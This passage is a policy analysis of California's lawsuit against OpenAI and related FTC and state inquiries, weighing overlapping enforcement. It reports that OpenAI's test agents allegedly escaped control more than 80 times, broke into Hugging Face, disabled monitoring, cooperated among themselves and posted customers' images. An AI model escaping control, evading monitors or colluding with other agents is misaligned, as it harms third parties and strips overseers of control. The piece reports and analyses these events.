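California appears to rely little, if at all, on SB 53. The caption of its complaint cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws, and Boone's account of the suit mentions no claim under SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, through the "unlawful" branch of the unfair competition law. If it doesn't, the first big enforcement case over a frontier developer's testing will rest entirely on laws that predate frontier AI.

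### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI doesn't deny the break-in. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Since July, he said, the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. He also said OpenAI had dealt constructively with Bonta's office, which contradicts the allegation of stonewalling. A California defendant normally has 30 days from service to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer isn't due before mid-December.

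OpenAI is right that it isn't alone. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported unexpected or uncontrolled behavior by their models, Mills writes, and none of them faces a state nuisance suit over it. However, the California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

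The argument is weaker as a legal defense. A company can't excuse a misleading promise by showing that its competitors made the same mistake. On the nuisance claim, the argument might even help the state, because if every laboratory knew that agents could escape, OpenAI had more reason to expect that its own would.

It is a better argument about how states choose their targets. Posner and McChesney would expect an elected official to go after the best-known company, which is OpenAI. But OpenAI also had the most publicized break-in and, if the allegations are true, withheld documents, so any competent enforcer might have started with it. The FTC has sent demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so far spreading its attention more evenly than California has.

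### Did California find anything new?

Supporters of several enforcers would expect the state to find facts that the federal inquiry had missed. The best candidate is the count of more than 80 losses of control. Axios had reported on September 26, Walker notes, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential security incidents, so the public already knew that the problem was large. California added OpenAI's own count of the cases in which the company had lost control.

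The FTC doesn't publish the evidence it gathers during an investigation, so whether it had that number is unknown. The timing, at least, counts against Posner's charge that states "free ride" on federal work. California served its subpoena two weeks before the FTC sent its demands, and it sued without any federal findings to rely on.

However, California depended heavily on other people's findings. Hugging Face detected the attack, outside researchers had reported the cooperation among agents, and OpenAI had disclosed the disabled monitoring. Bonta also cites a research report, published by OpenAI in November, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state says its own subpoena produced little beyond public information. This reliance resembles the shared-evidence problem described earlier.

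Even so, California's complaint put the 80 incidents in a court file that other states, customers and Congress can read, whereas an FTC inquiry can end with no complaint and no explanation. Another enforcer can therefore be useful even when it discovers little that the first one doesn't know.

### Repeated demands and possible conflicts

Critics of overlapping enforcement would expect OpenAI to face duplicate or contradictory demands, and the duplication has begun. California's subpoena covered cybersecurity incidents and model risks, according to Mills, and the FTC has also asked for records on incidents and safeguards. Delaware has served a subpoena too. The FTC's questions go further, covering marketing and privacy, which suits an agency that enforces consumer protection law.

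The burden of this duplication is hard to judge. Once a company's lawyers have collected and reviewed a set of documents, sending a second copy to another office takes little extra work. If California's account is accurate, OpenAI hasn't handed over enough for the repetition to have been much of a burden. The companies would have a better complaint if they said that engineers who should be fixing the test environment are preparing evidence instead, but OpenAI doesn't say this in its published replies.

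No one has shown that any two of the demands are impossible to obey together. The requests for court orders carry more risk of conflict. Florida wants OpenAI to stop developing new models until it has independent safeguards, and California wants changes to the company's development and testing. One judge might accept OpenAI's four outside evaluators as independent, while another might find them too close to the company. OpenAI could probably still comply with both orders by meeting the stricter one, so Florida, which has no frontier law of its own, might end up setting the rule for a company based in California.

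The FTC's chair and California also disagree, more subtly, about AI companies' warnings of danger. Ferguson has said that the companies are trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would shut out smaller competitors, according to Walker. Bonta uses OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the company knew the danger, and he accuses it of failing to act.

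Ferguson's remark isn't a legal claim, and it may have nothing to do with the inquiry. But a developer's lawyer could conclude from the two officials that frank warnings bring trouble from both sides, and advise the developer to say less. Rose feared a similar effect in securities law.

### Were the enforcers working together?

Federal and state actions twice fell on the same day, which could suggest coordination but may well be coincidence. California served its subpoena on the day the FTC confirmed its inquiry. The FTC probably didn't choose that date, because its confirmation followed a report in the New York Post. Two weeks later, the FTC sent its demands on the same day that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

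Federal law lets the FTC share documents from an investigation with state law enforcers who promise to keep them confidential. If OpenAI answers the FTC more fully than it answered Bonta, California could ask for those records. It isn't publicly known whether the two offices have discussed this.

The states have mostly acted separately on the break-in. California and Delaware coordinated their review of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, but California sued alone in November and Delaware has its own investigation. The chatbot cases are also separate. By November at least eight states were suing over chatbots, according to Boone, and the coalition's June subpoena covered many of the same issues. OpenAI therefore faces different groups of states on different subjects, and no single settlement would end all of the cases.

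A national standard with shared reporting would have helped most here. Under the July FRONTIER Act, California could have opted in to receive developers' reports of losses of control. If each of the 80 incidents met the bill's definition, California would have had many of the facts it spent the autumn asking for. But the reports would have depended on OpenAI noticing that its agents had escaped, and according to the state, OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. California would also have had to wait for federal officials to pass the reports on, so its own subpoena power would still have offered some protection against delay.

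### What changed, and why

OpenAI changed several practices before any enforcer had won anything. It paused training on September 25 and abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra by September 28, before California served its subpoena or the FTC sent its demands. According to Mills, it had also proposed national and international systems for reporting incidents in September.

That doesn't prove enforcement was irrelevant. The Republican attorneys general had demanded in August that OpenAI halt some high-risk tests, and California announced its investigation sometime in September. A company that expects a lawsuit has reason to improve its record first, which is how an expected penalty is supposed to work. But OpenAI also had investors to reassure before a stock market listing, customers whose images its agents had posted online, and its own researchers' concerns about the new model. An outsider can't separate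 these motives by looking at the dates.

The end of the pause is a little more informative, because OpenAI resumed training on October 1, one day after the FTC's confirmation and California's subpoena. Those two steps evidently weren't enough to prolong the pause, although the company may have finished the fixes it wanted to make.

The use of outside evaluators is the change most likely to have been influenced by California. OpenAI announced the program on the day Bonta sued. It must have arranged the program earlier, because four organizations had to agree to it, but it may have known that a lawsuit was coming and chosen the date accordingly. The program gives the evaluators access to evidence from testing before a model's release. Because the program is voluntary, OpenAI can narrow or cancel that access later. A court order or consent decree would remove that choice, so the lawsuit could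 still matter even if OpenAI has already adopted most of what California wants.

Anthropic is a rough comparison case for OpenAI. Its agents have also broken into outside systems, and it faces the same FTC inquiry, but California has not sued it over the break-ins. If OpenAI's agents escape less often over the next year and Anthropic's do not, the state suit would plausibly be part of the reason. The comparison would be weak evidence because it covers only two companies, and each decides which incidents to report. It would be stronger if the new outside evaluators, or the auditors that Illinois will require, counted the escapes.
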